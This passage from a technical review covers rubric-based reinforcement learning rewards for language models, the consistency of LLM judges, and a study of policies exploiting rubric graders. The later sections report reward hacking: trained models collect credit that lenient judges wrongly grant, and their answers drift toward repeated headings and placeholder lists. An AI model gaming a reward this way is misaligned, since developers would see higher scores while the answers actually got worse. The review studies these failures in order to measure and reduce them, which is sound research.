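| Imitation, then GRPO with LexRM | 8.54 | 66.7 | 56.4 |

The result on Element is the most convincing. After imitation training, GRPO with LexRM added 6 points, while a reward for matching the known answer added almost nothing. The test compares the model's output with known charges, legal articles, sentences and sums of money, so the gain doesn't depend on a grader's preferences. Accuracy in predicting the length of a prison sentence rose from 46.8% to 56.7%.

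For Style and Chain, imitation produced most of the improvement. LexRM added only 0.4 points to the Chain score, too little to show that the model reasons better. A language model also does at least some of the scoring in both tests, and no lawyers assessed the trained models' answers.

Cai and colleagues attribute the benefit to rewarding several aspects of an answer instead of only its result. To show this, they would also need to train a policy with Skywork, which chose answers about as well as LexRM. Combining all three dimensions into a single reward remains an unsolved problem. When the team merged the three reward models into one, accuracy in choosing the better-styled text fell from 81.8% to 69.8%.

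### Rewarding the search for the law

A model that looks up the law can make mistakes in its search, before it starts writing its answer. Yang and colleagues apply rubrics to the search. Their model reads the facts of a Chinese criminal case, searches statutes, court interpretations, sentencing guidelines and precedents, and predicts the articles, charges and prison term. In the borrowed phone example, searching for "elements of the crime of fraud" would assume that the crime was fraud, which is the question in dispute. A better query would include the decisive facts and the distinction between theft and fraud.

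A language model writes the rubrics by comparing successful and failed attempts at the same case and identifying what the better searches had in common. The reward combines the average quality of the searches with the correctness of the prediction. After each round of training, the team revises the rubrics using the improved model's attempts.

The trained model averaged 61.5 over 12 measures on two datasets, compared with 59.9 for ordinary GRPO, which rewards the result, and 60.4 for an existing method that rewards search queries on general principles. The gain is small, and even the best model predicted the prison term correctly in only 22% to 26% of cases. But the actual judgments are known, so the improvement can be confirmed without relying on a grader.

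### False credit

Most rubric rewards add up criteria as if they were independent. An answer can therefore earn points for a step even when the condition that gives the step its value is missing, an error that *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (June 2026) calls false credit propagation. Penalties can go wrong in the same way. A reply should lose points for omitting a warning about medical uncertainty only if it gives clinical advice.

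The paper's remedy, GEAR, represents the dependencies as a graph. Before training, a small language model reads the question and the rubric and links each criterion to those it depends on. If an earlier criterion is unmet, the later one keeps 60% of its credit when the link is weak, 20% when it is strong, and none when the earlier criterion determines whether the later one applies.

In practice, the judge may be unsure about a criterion and give it a score between 0 and 1. Suppose a later criterion has a score p from the judge, the criterion it depends on has an adjusted score q, and the link keeps a share λ. The later criterion's adjusted score is then

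p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

If it depends on several criteria, GEAR multiplies p by one such bracket for each. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores divided by the sum of the positive weights.

An invented rubric for the car question shows the effect. It awards 4 points for relying on the correct statute, 4 for applying the statute to the facts and 2 for a conclusion that follows from the application. One answer overlooks the article on liens. It relies on the article that ranks mortgages and pledges by date, works carefully through the dates and concludes that the mortgage creditor gets paid before the repairer. The judge looks at each criterion separately and marks the statute as wrong, but accepts the application and the conclusion. A plain sum gives

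(0 + 4 + 2) / 10 = 0.60

Suppose both links are strong. The application depends on the statute, so its adjusted score is 1 × (0 + 1 × 0.2) = 0.2. The conclusion depends on the application, so its adjusted score is 1 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.36. The reward is

(4 × 0 + 4 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.36) / 10 = 0.15

A second answer cites the correct article and stops there. The table also includes hard gating, a rule that removes all credit for a step if an earlier step fails.

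| Answer | Plain sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statute, well applied | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Correct statute, not applied | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

With a plain sum, GRPO would favour the answer that gives the owner the wrong order of payment. Both other rules reverse this.

In this example, the conclusion oddly keeps a larger share of its credit (0.36) than the application it rests on (0.2), because the effect of the wrong statute weakens with each link. Adding a direct link from the statute to the conclusion would fix this by reducing the conclusion's share to 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.07. The result therefore depends on which links the language model draws.

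Dependencies also increase the effect of the judge's mistakes on the score. If the judge wrongly rejected the statute in a perfect answer, a plain sum would still give 0.60, but GEAR would give 0.15. The model in LexRubric's example cited no articles, but it applied the correct rules and reached the correct order. A graph that made the reasoning depend on the citation would remove credit for this sound advice.

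Careful wording can prevent some false credit without a graph. LexRubric's criteria for the car state the correct order of payment, so an answer that applied the wrong statute and put the mortgage first would fail them. The risk of false credit is greatest with general criteria such as "applies the law clearly to the facts".

### Training with the graph

*Mitigating False Credit Propagation* tests GEAR on health, writing and legal tasks. For law, it used 250 case-analysis questions from PLawBench, 200 for training and 50 for testing. Qwen3-8B graded the training answers, and the larger Qwen3-32B graded the test answers. The scores are averages over three training runs.

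| Model trained | Plain sum | Hard gating | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.4 | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.5 | 66.7 | 76.9 |

Scores varied by less than a point between runs, so the ranking is unlikely to be due to random variation in training, though the test had only 50 questions. When the team graded the answers with PLawBench's own procedure and Gemini as judge, GEAR still scored 6.3 points higher than the plain sum. Hard gating did worse than the plain sum, probably because one mistake by the judge can cancel the credit for good work.

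The size of the gain is surprising. The legal rubrics had only four criteria and about two links each, and 29% had no links, so GEAR gives those the same reward as a plain sum. HealthBench rubrics had about 11 links each, but the gain for Qwen2.5-7B was slightly smaller (6.2 points, compared with 6.8 for law). If false credit explained the whole improvement, we would expect rubrics with more links to benefit more.

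Another experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from simply stating the dependencies. The team wrote each condition into the criterion that depends on it and went back to the plain sum. The average score across both models and all three domains rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewriting the criteria thus produced more than half of the gain without changing the reward formula.

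The team also measured false credit directly and found that GEAR cut it by 96.5%, according to the judge's own scores. One unmet condition still leaves 20% of the credit if the link is strong and 60% if it is weak, so most of the false credit must have involved criteria that did not apply at all or had several unmet conditions. The result is weaker evidence about the kind of error in the car example.

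GEAR also removes some credit that an answer deserves. In 300 cases labelled by people, it kept 65% of the credit for later steps whose conditions were met, compared with 23% for hard gating.

People who compared 250 pairs of answers preferred the GEAR-trained model's answer in 73% of the comparisons that weren't ties. But they judged how well the answers matched the rubric, and legal experts were not asked whether the answers were correct. In a separate check of 180 links, annotators considered 92% valid but did not look for links that the language model had missed.

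GEAR can express that a step needs all of its conditions, but not that any one of them would be enough. Legal arguments often have alternative grounds. In PLawBench's lottery dispute, the model challenged a receipt on the ground of fraud and lost points for not also considering a serious misunderstanding. If either ground would defeat the receipt, a lawyer needs to prove only one, but GEAR would reduce the credit for the conclusion because the other is missing.

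## How consistently language-model judges apply criteria

Every scoring formula starts from the judge's decisions. Researchers check those decisions by having the judge grade the same answer again, rewording the judge's instructions, giving the answer to other judges, or comparing the results with experts' grades. A judge can pass some of these tests and fail others, so calling it "reliable" means little without saying which tests it passed.

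### Repeating a score without getting it right

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two judges, both small open models that can run on a local computer. Each judge graded 300 answers three times, giving one overall score from 0 to 100 based on a rubric that covered correctness, instruction following, completeness, clarity and writing constraints. Nine people scored the same answers.

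| | LLaMA-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average distance from people's score | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average excess over people's score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

LLaMA gave the same score on repeated judgments more often than Qwen did, but its scores were further from the human scores. The human raters' scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, so disagreement among the raters can't explain LLaMA's distance from them.

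Repeatability is easy to achieve. A judge that gave every answer 70 would be perfectly repeatable, and a model set to always choose its most probable next word will usually produce the same score again. The low correlations may not hold for stronger judges, because the judges tested were small and a very small version of GPT-2 wrote the answers.

### A model that separates the judge from the texts

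A judge's scores vary because texts differ in quality and because the judge is imperfect. In *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) separate these causes with item response theory, a method from exam design. They treat the texts as pupils and different wordings of the judge's instructions as exam questions. Yazdani and colleagues had used the same theory, but with criteria as the questions.

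They wrote four versions of each instruction. One was the original, one had typing errors in five words, one had three extra line breaks, and one replaced five verbs or adjectives with synonyms. The graded response model then gives the probability that a text receives a score of at least k:

P(score ≥ k) = 1/(1 + e^(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the text's quality, which is the same under every wording. The formula is the one Yazdani and colleagues used, except that each score k has its own threshold βₖ in place of a single difficulty. Each wording has its own thresholds and its own α, which sets how sharply the chance of scoring at least k rises with quality. Suppose α is 2 and a text has a quality of 1. If the threshold for a 4 is 0.5, the text has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If the typing errors raise the threshold to 1, the same text's chance falls to 50%.

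Choi and colleagues derive two measures of consistency from the fitted model. For one of them, C_V, they group the texts by the score they received, calculate how much θ varies within each group, and average the results for each of the four wordings. C_V is the standard deviation of these four averages divided by their mean. If the averages are 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.28, C_V is 0.035/0.22 = 0.16, which is above their limit of 0.10.

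C_V can miss some changes in scores. If a new wording lowered every score by one point, the same texts would still be grouped together, so C_V would be zero. That shift wouldn't affect GRPO, because it subtracts the group's average, but it would change a benchmark score.

The second measure, ρ, shows how well the judge's scores distinguish between texts. It is the variance of the estimated qualities divided by the sum of that variance and the average uncertainty of the estimates. A ρ of 0.7, the team's minimum, means that 70% of the variation reflects differences between texts and 30% is measurement error.

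### Which criteria were stable

Choi and colleagues tested seven judges on 14 criteria for summaries, conversations and chatbot responses, and also on images. No judge met both standards on every criterion. Some of the results for text are below.

| Criterion | Range of ρ | Judges meeting both standards (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of a summary | 0.83–0.93 | 3 |
| Fluency of a summary | 0.81–0.92 | 2 |
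| Coherence of a summary | 0.84–0.94 | 2 |
| Factual consistency of a summary | 0.55–0.91 | 2 |
| Helpfulness of a response | 0.64–0.86 | 2 |
| Coherence of a response | 0.40–0.68 | 0 |
| Understandability of a conversational reply | 0.34–0.53 | 0 |

The team writes that ρ was consistently high for every summary criterion, but four of the seven judges fell below 0.7 on factual consistency.

Stability under rewording depended on the judge as much as on the criterion. GPT-4o was steadier than GPT-4o-mini for factual consistency (C_V of 0.05 compared with 0.92), but GPT-4o-mini was steadier for summary coherence (0.06 compared with 0.29). A developer therefore needs to test even criteria listed as stable on the judge that will apply them.

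To find out what makes judges more consistent, the team gave them more detailed instructions for the conversation criteria. Averaged over three of these criteria and six judges, C_V fell from 0.25 to 0.17, while ρ stayed at 0.80. Scores became less sensitive to wording but did not distinguish between replies any better. Also asking for step-by-step reasoning helped several judges but roughly doubled GPT-4o-mini's C_V on most criteria.

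Widening the scale from three points to five raised ρ to at least 0.90 on the same three criteria. A seven-point scale did not consistently raise it further.

### What a high or low ρ can hide

Choi and colleagues interpret a low ρ as a sign that a model "lacks fundamental capability to serve as a judge". Zhu (2026) objects in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* that ρ also depends on how much the texts differ in quality. Suppose the uncertainty has a variance of 0.2. If the texts' quality has a variance of 0.8, ρ is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80. If the texts are more similar, with a variance of 0.2, ρ is only 0.50, although the judge is just as precise.

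Zhu showed that KR-20, an older statistic that measures whether a set of yes-or-no criteria ranks answers consistently, does not reliably indicate how accurately a judge applies those criteria. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 180 short science answers against ten criteria each. Zhu had assembled the answers from prepared sentences and so knew the correct label for every criterion. KR-20 was 0.522 for the judge's decisions and 0.523 for the correct labels, which contain no judging errors. In simulations with the judge's error rate held at 4.7%, changing only the variety of the answers moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68.

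This may explain the low ρ for understandability. If nearly all the replies were understandable, even an excellent judge would have found little difference between them.

A high ρ can be misleading too, because the calculation uses only the judge's own scores. A judge that consistently rewarded length could get a high ρ by separating long texts from short ones. In the study by Choi and colleagues, image judges had ρ values of 0.80 to 0.96, higher than most text judges, but their scores had almost no correlation with people's. For text, the correlations were between 0.2 and 0.5.

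### What rewording costs

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) counted changed decisions directly, which C_V doesn't do, using 25 judges and 880 items. They gave the judge each item with one instruction, with the same instruction again, and with a reworded one. For example, they reworded "Is this statement factually correct?" as "Is the following statement accurate?"

Repeating the same instruction is necessary because a judge's scores may change even without rewording. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 99.8% of summaries the same coherence score when it was given the same instruction twice, and 79.2% when the wording changed. Rewording therefore reduced agreement by 20.6 percentage points. The average reductions across judges were as follows.

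| Task | Possible answers | Agreement lost |
|---|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence | 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Check a statement's accuracy | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
| Choose the better response | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant passage | A or B | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss of more than 2 points as large enough to matter. Only the losses for coherence and accuracy were clearly above 2 points once they allowed for similarities between models from the same company.

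Most of the extra loss on coherence came from the five-point scale. When the team counted scores of 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. Many of the changes were between neighbouring scores. A wider scale can separate texts better, as Choi and colleagues found, but a change of wording is also more likely to alter the score. The yes-or-no task is the closest comparison for rubrics. If its rate applied to a rubric with 20 criteria, rewording the instructions would change about one decision beyond those that would change anyway.

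A judge that is already inconsistent can also produce a small measured loss. When the team ran Haiku through an agent program that sent items in batches, Haiku repeated only 68.4% of its coherence scores, and the measured loss from rewording dropped from 20.6 to 12.4 points. The team therefore did not interpret results for judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time.

Larger judges were not reliably more stable. Increasing the size of Qwen3 models from 8 to 32 billion parameters brought no consistent gain. In Choi and colleagues' results, the largest Qwen model was less stable than a smaller one on helpfulness (0.37 compared with 0.27) and response coherence (0.78 compared with 0.21), although they conclude that size helps for text.

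The JudgeSense results assume that the paired instructions are equivalent. JudgeSense used a program to check the pairs' structure and published all the pairs, but did not have anyone independently judge whether the instructions are equivalent. The benchmark also includes no OpenAI models as judges.

### Six judges and three statistics

For InfiMed-ORBIT, the medical training method that retrieves HealthBench criteria, Wang and colleagues had six models apply generated rubrics to 200 cases. The judges were GPT-4.1, two open models from OpenAI and three Qwen3 models. Their agreement looks modest or almost perfect, depending on the statistic used.

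Cohen's kappa for individual criteria averaged 0.439 over all pairs of judges. The best match for GPT-4.1 was GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.653. For the total score of a case, the intraclass correlation was 0.881, but this describes the average of all six judges. If r is the value for a single judge, the value for a panel of six is

6r / (1 + 5r)

and 0.881 corresponds to an r of about 0.55. The average is more dependable because some of the judges' errors cancel. In training, however, Wang and colleagues used one judge at a time, so the lower figure is more relevant to the reward. Even that figure describes differences between cases, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question.

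The third statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, was reported as 0.999. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. If half of the labels were "met", chance disagreement would be 50%, and an alpha of 0.999 would mean that two judges disagreed on about one decision in 2,000. Kappa would then be close to 1 as well.

Wang and colleagues attribute the high alpha to the imbalance between "met" and "not met", but imbalance lowers alpha, just as it lowers kappa. The two physicians in the earlier example, who mostly chose "met", had a kappa of 0.23, and their alpha would be about 0.24. Differences in strictness between judges also tend to lower alpha relative to kappa. The alpha of 0.999 must therefore be a mistake or describe something other than the yes-or-no decisions behind the kappa of 0.439.

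The physician who reviewed the criteria for 60 disputed cases also graded the answers. GPT-OSS-120B matched the physician on 79.6% of criteria, with a kappa of 0.578. Its total scores ranked the cases in nearly the same order as the physician's (a correlation of 0.888), another sign that mistakes on single criteria partly cancel out in the total.

The choice of judge also affected the trained model. The policy scored 13.6 on HealthBench Hard when trained with Qwen3-4B as the judge and 17.9 when trained with Qwen3-30B. GPT-OSS-120B did the final grading in both cases.

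### Judges and clinicians in Rwanda

Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026), in *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested how closely language-model judges agree with local experts. Five judges and six Rwandan clinicians graded answers to questions from community health workers. Five language models and other Rwandan clinicians had written the answers. The graders scored every answer from 1 to 5 on the same 11 criteria. The researchers measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

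| Who graded the same answers | Average kappa |
|---|---|
| The same judge twice | 0.90 |
| Two different judges | 0.53 |
| Two clinicians | 0.32 |
| A judge and a clinician | 0.22 |

The judges agreed with one another much more than with the clinicians, perhaps because they shared assumptions that the clinicians did not. The clinicians had discussed any scores more than one point apart, so agreement between their independent scores was probably even lower than 0.32.

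The statistics conflict here too. By Krippendorff's alpha, calculated over each whole group, the clinicians agreed with each other slightly more than the judges did (0.55 compared with 0.50). Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was far more lenient than the other judges, raised the judges' alpha by 0.04.

Williams and colleagues then asked whether each judge's average score on a criterion was within 0.2 points of the clinicians'. Claude Opus 4.1 met this standard on four of the 11 criteria, more than any other single judge. GPT-5 was too harsh on eight, and Gemini was too lenient on eight. A weighted panel of judges met the standard on five, but a panel with equal weights met it on only one. Because the test compared averages, a judge could meet the standard while disagreeing with the clinicians about many individual answers.

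None of the judges assessed potential for demographic bias accurately. They gave nearly all answers a perfect score, while the clinicians found bias in some of them. Combining the judges into a panel can't correct this error, because they all make it.

These results are less favourable than OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4.1 with physicians on HealthBench. The rubrics may explain part of the difference, because HealthBench uses yes-or-no criteria and Williams and colleagues used broad scales such as "Understanding of Local Context". MedGemma's and GPT-5's ratings were further from the clinicians' when the answers were in Kinyarwanda instead of English. Even the most expensive judge was cheaper than a clinician, at about $0.12 per English answer compared with $9.17.

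### Favouring one's own kind

Williams and colleagues also tested whether graders preferred answers from their own group. An odds ratio above 1 means they tended to score those answers higher.

| Grader | Odds ratio for its own group |
|---|---|
| Clinicians, for answers by clinicians | 2.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.66 |
| GPT-5 | 1.23 |
| GPT-OSS | 1.05 |
| MedGemma | 0.79 |

The clinicians showed the strongest preference for answers from their own group, and GPT-OSS showed no clear preference. Claude had no answers from its own model family to grade. The ratios could reflect favouritism or a real difference in quality. For example, the clinicians may have scored local colleagues higher because the colleagues' advice suited Rwandan clinics better.

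A judge's preference for one model family can distort a benchmark that compares companies' models. In GRPO, all the answers in a group come from the same policy, so an equal bonus for each answer cancels out when their rewards are compared. But if the judge prefers features of its own family's writing, answers with more of those features still earn more reward.

### Errors on single criteria

When judging Zhu's science answers, Haiku marked 10.4% of the missing elements as present but only 0.1% of the present elements as missing. Many of the missing elements had been replaced by a distractor, a sentence on the same subject that made a different claim. A judge that checks loosely for the topic would accept the distractor.

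The overall error rate of 4.7% does not show this leniency. Five of the 130 criteria accounted for 25 of the 85 errors, so rewriting a few criteria might remove a large share of the errors. The test covers only one judge and artificial answers, but its labels are correct by construction, which is true of few other tests.

Haiku gave all ten decisions for an answer in one reply. Its errors tended to occur together within the same answers, so they would cancel out less than independent errors when the decisions are summed. Grading each criterion in a separate call might make the errors more independent, because the earlier decisions wouldn't be in the judge's context, but it would take ten calls per answer instead of one. Zhu did not compare the two methods.

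In *PReMISE*, Roy, Pujari and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of using criteria to choose the better of two answers. The judge either read all the criteria and gave its verdict immediately, or scored the answers on each criterion first. They tested three judges with seven sets of criteria. Verdicts given after scoring matched human preferences more often than immediate verdicts in 11 of the 21 comparisons, less often in nine and equally often in one.

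Scoring each criterion first raised the accuracy of the smallest judge, Qwen3-32B, by 1.2 percentage points on average but lowered that of the largest, Kimi K2.5, by 0.6. Gunjal and colleagues had similarly found that rubrics helped their smallest judge most. The judges in the present experiment saw all the criteria before giving a verdict, whether or not they scored each one first, so the results don't show what would happen if each criterion were scored in a separate call.

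### Fixed rubrics and quoted evidence

*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RULERS, a system intended to make judges more consistent. A language model first converts a human rubric into a detailed checklist with rules for evidence. The judge then uses this same version for every text, so it doesn't reinterpret criteria such as "well organised" each time.

For each item on the checklist, the judge decides whether the feature is absent (0), partly present (1) or clearly present (2), and cites evidence from the text. A program checks that the evidence follows the rules for that type of item. The scores are then added up and converted to the rubric's scale. For example, if the four items for an essay's organisation score 2, 1, 2 and 0, the total is 5 of 8 points. On a scale from 1 to 6, that becomes 1 + 5 × 5/8 = 4.1, which rounds to 4.

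Finally, RULERS uses 200 texts scored by people to learn how the judge's results correspond to human scores. This corrects for a judge that is generally too strict or lenient. The table shows agreement with human scores on student essays, measured with the same form of kappa as in the Rwandan study.

| Judge | One direct score | Separate scores for each quality | RULERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
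| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.72 |

With RULERS, the smallest judge came close to the others. The gains were less consistent on summaries, where GPT-4o's agreement rose from 0.17 with direct scoring to 0.42, but Llama-3.1-8B did better with an ordinary checklist (0.26) than with RULERS (0.21).

RULERS had an advantage in this comparison because it was calibrated on the 200 human-scored texts and the other methods were not. Hong and colleagues report that, in further tests, this calibration did not explain all of the gains. They also report that RULERS scores changed less when they reworded the rubric.

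Checking a quotation can expose evidence the judge made up, but it can't show that the passage supports the decision. A criterion such as "does not recommend aspirin" may also have no passage to quote. The calibration needs many scored texts for the same rubric, so it suits an essay exam better than HealthBench, where most rubrics apply to only one conversation.

### Testing a criterion's wording

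Roy and colleagues at Amazon check the rubric itself for faults. Three language models vote on whether each criterion tests a single behaviour, avoids contradictions, can be checked from the conversation, describes high and low scores concretely, and makes clear when it applies. The team then measures whether judges using the rubric agree with one another and whether each judge is consistent with itself.

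They compared their own rubrics, which a model derives from human preferences, with those from five other methods: CritiQ, Auto-Rubric, Inverse CAI, AgentEval and AutoRule. All are fixed rubrics. In the table, a changed verdict means the same judge chose the other answer when it compared the pair again.

| Rubric | Wording tests passed (of 5) | Agreement between judges (alpha) | Changed verdicts |
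|---|---|---|---|
| CritiQ | 4.40 | 0.36 | 35% |
| PReMISE | 4.21 | 0.53 | 26% |
| Auto-Rubric | 3.94 | 0.32 | 14% |
| Inverse CAI | 3.44 | 0.56 | 38% |
| AgentEval | 3.38 | 0.58 | 28% |
| AutoRule | 2.12 | 0.51 | 26% |

CritiQ's criteria passed the most wording tests, but judges agreed much less when using them than when using AgentEval's. With Auto-Rubric, the fewest verdicts changed, but judges agreed with each other least, so each judge applied its own interpretation fairly consistently. Some of these differences may come from rubric length, which ranges from about three criteria to 26.

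Roy and colleagues offer two ways to repair a rubric, one of which is to keep only the criteria on which the answer people preferred usually scores higher. This raised the judges' accuracy in predicting human preferences from 65.0% to 68.6%, about the same as Auto-Rubric's 68.7%.

The other repair deals with answers that satisfy a criterion's wording but defeat its purpose. A fluent reply about a shop's returns policy might score high for helpfulness even though it gives the time limit as 60 days instead of 30. One model tried to write such answers, and another checked whether those with high scores violated the criterion's intent. The system then revised the criteria, for example by capping the score when a stated fault is present. The share of these attempts that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement between judges barely changed (an alpha of 0.531 before and 0.519 after).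 Both success rates depend on the checking model, whose findings of a violation matched the majority of three human annotators 72.7% of the time.

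## An experiment on models that learn to exploit their rubrics

When a judge wrongly marks criteria as met during training, the policy can learn to write more of whatever earned those marks. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy's reward rises but the quality that the reward is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI published an experiment that separates two ways a model can exploit a rubric. The judge may give credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, or it may apply the rubric correctly but the rubric omits something important. A better judge should reduce the first problem but can't fix the second.

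### Four training runs and a panel of judges

Mahmoud and colleagues used the basic method of Rubrics as Rewards to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on either 12,519 medical questions or 19,806 science questions. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a public collection written by language models. For each subject, one run used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and an otherwise identical run used a strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. The weak judge is a realistic choice because it is much cheaper and Gunjal and colleagues had used it in their original experiments.

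A reference panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded answers, but its grades did not influence training. The panel used the same criteria, weights and instructions as the training judge, so any gap between their scores comes from different judgments about whether an answer meets the criteria.

Before training, the team compared each judge with the panel's majority vote on the untrained policy's answers. The percentages below are shares of all criteria.

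| Judge | Subject | Agreement | Wrongly "met" | Wrongly "not met" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

An error rate of 10.3% is serious here because the panel gave the untrained policy only about a quarter of the available medical score. If the policy met a quarter of the criteria, the weak judge would have marked about 28.5% as met (25 − 6.8 + 10.3), and more than a third of those marks would have been wrong. For the strong judge, the same estimate gives a little under a fifth.

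The panel can also be wrong. Medical and science experts labelled about 3,200 criteria per subject, and the panel's members had macro-F1 scores of 0.79 to 0.81 against those labels. GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, scored 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science, so the panel is a better guide. But GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge, scored 0.80 in both subjects, within the same range as the panel's members. This test therefore gives little reason to trust the panel over the strong judge when they disagree.

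### The exploitation rate

A policy's score can rise because its answers improve or because it exploits the judge's mistakes. To separate these causes, Mahmoud and colleagues graded answers to 300 test questions every 25 training steps and looked only at newly credited criteria. These are criteria that the training judge marked as met at that step but not 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject.

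An invented example shows the calculation for one answer about a child's fever.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge, 25 steps ago | Judge, now | Panel members who accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the signs that call for urgent care | 5 | Not met | Met | 3 |
| Doses medicine by the child's weight | 3 | Not met | Met | 0 |
| Advises plenty of fluids | 2 | Not met | Met | 1 |
| Explains when to call back | 2 | Met | Met | 0 |

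The first three criteria are newly credited, with a total weight of 10. The panel unanimously rejects only the second, so the rate is 3/10, or 30%. The fluids criterion doesn't count because one panel member accepted it, and the last doesn't count because the judge had already credited it. A majority vote would give a rate of 50%, so requiring unanimous rejection makes the measure cautious.

With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that a stronger judge reduces exploitation without eliminating it. But the strong judge's medical rate is close to the share of undeserved credit it probably gave before training, so it may reflect ordinary judging errors rather than errors the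 policy learned to exploit.

The weak judge's rate can also rise simply because real improvements run out. In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, so the panel also accepted much of what the policy first learned. The panel's score then levelled off and slipped to 0.360 by step 450, while the training judge's score kept rising. With few real gains left, a larger share of the new credit was undeserved.

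Larger policies behaved similarly. Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak medical run with Qwen2.5 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters. The panel gave these models higher scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Even the largest is small compared with a frontier model.

Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, using physicians' criteria and a different judge, GPT-4.1. The policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. The paper says the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its gain after the peak, but the published scores give about 19%. That policy still ended well above its starting point.

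The team trained each setting only once, so the size of the decline could differ in a second run, but a later experiment makes the pattern more credible. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained newer Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as judge and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers every 20 steps. For the 8-billion-parameter model on HealthBench Hard, the score Claude gave peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the score Claude gave fell 21.5 points from its peak.

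Yang and colleagues point out that a difference in strictness can't explain this. If Claude were harsher by a fixed amount, its scores would be lower throughout but would still rise with GPT-4o-mini's. The weak judge's errors were also almost always too lenient, since it rejected at most 3.1% of the criteria that Claude accepted. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists. The two research teams overlap, so the replication is not fully independent.

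### Three kinds of judge error

From the four runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases in which the judge gave credit and the whole panel refused it. GPT-5.4 used the judge's and the panel's explanations to describe each error, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions.

In the largest group, 36.0% of the cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. One criterion required at least three distinct items, each with an explanation, but the judge accepted an answer that only gave several relevant examples. The judge's instructions explicitly required every part to be met.

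In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for something the answer never stated. For example, a criterion required the answer to explain why a recommendation was necessary, but the answer only made the recommendation. A knowledgeable reader can often supply the missing reason, and the judge seems to have done so.

The remaining 29.4% are loose matches, in which the judge accepted a related idea or a sentence on the same topic. For example, one RubricHub criterion requires the answer to say that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy. A loose judge might accept an answer that says only that blood volume increases. Haiku made the same kind of mistake with Zhu's distractor sentences.

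The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the proportions were nearly the same for both judges, in both subjects and throughout training. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign of fundamental limits in checking rubrics. The rubrics may also explain it, because both judges in a subject worked from the same criteria, and a criterion with three parts can lead any judge to make the same error.

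### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

The second failure is clearest in the medical run with the strong judge. The panel of three models compared the final trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

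For the comparison without a rubric, each judge rated both answers from 1 to 7 on five qualities and overall. The team presented each pair in both orders and repeated the comparison on HealthBench conversations, which the policy had not trained on.

| Quality | Medical test, before | Medical test, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
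| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | 5.42 | 4.04 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | 5.82 | 5.56 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | 5.11 | 5.14 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | 4.64 | 4.41 |

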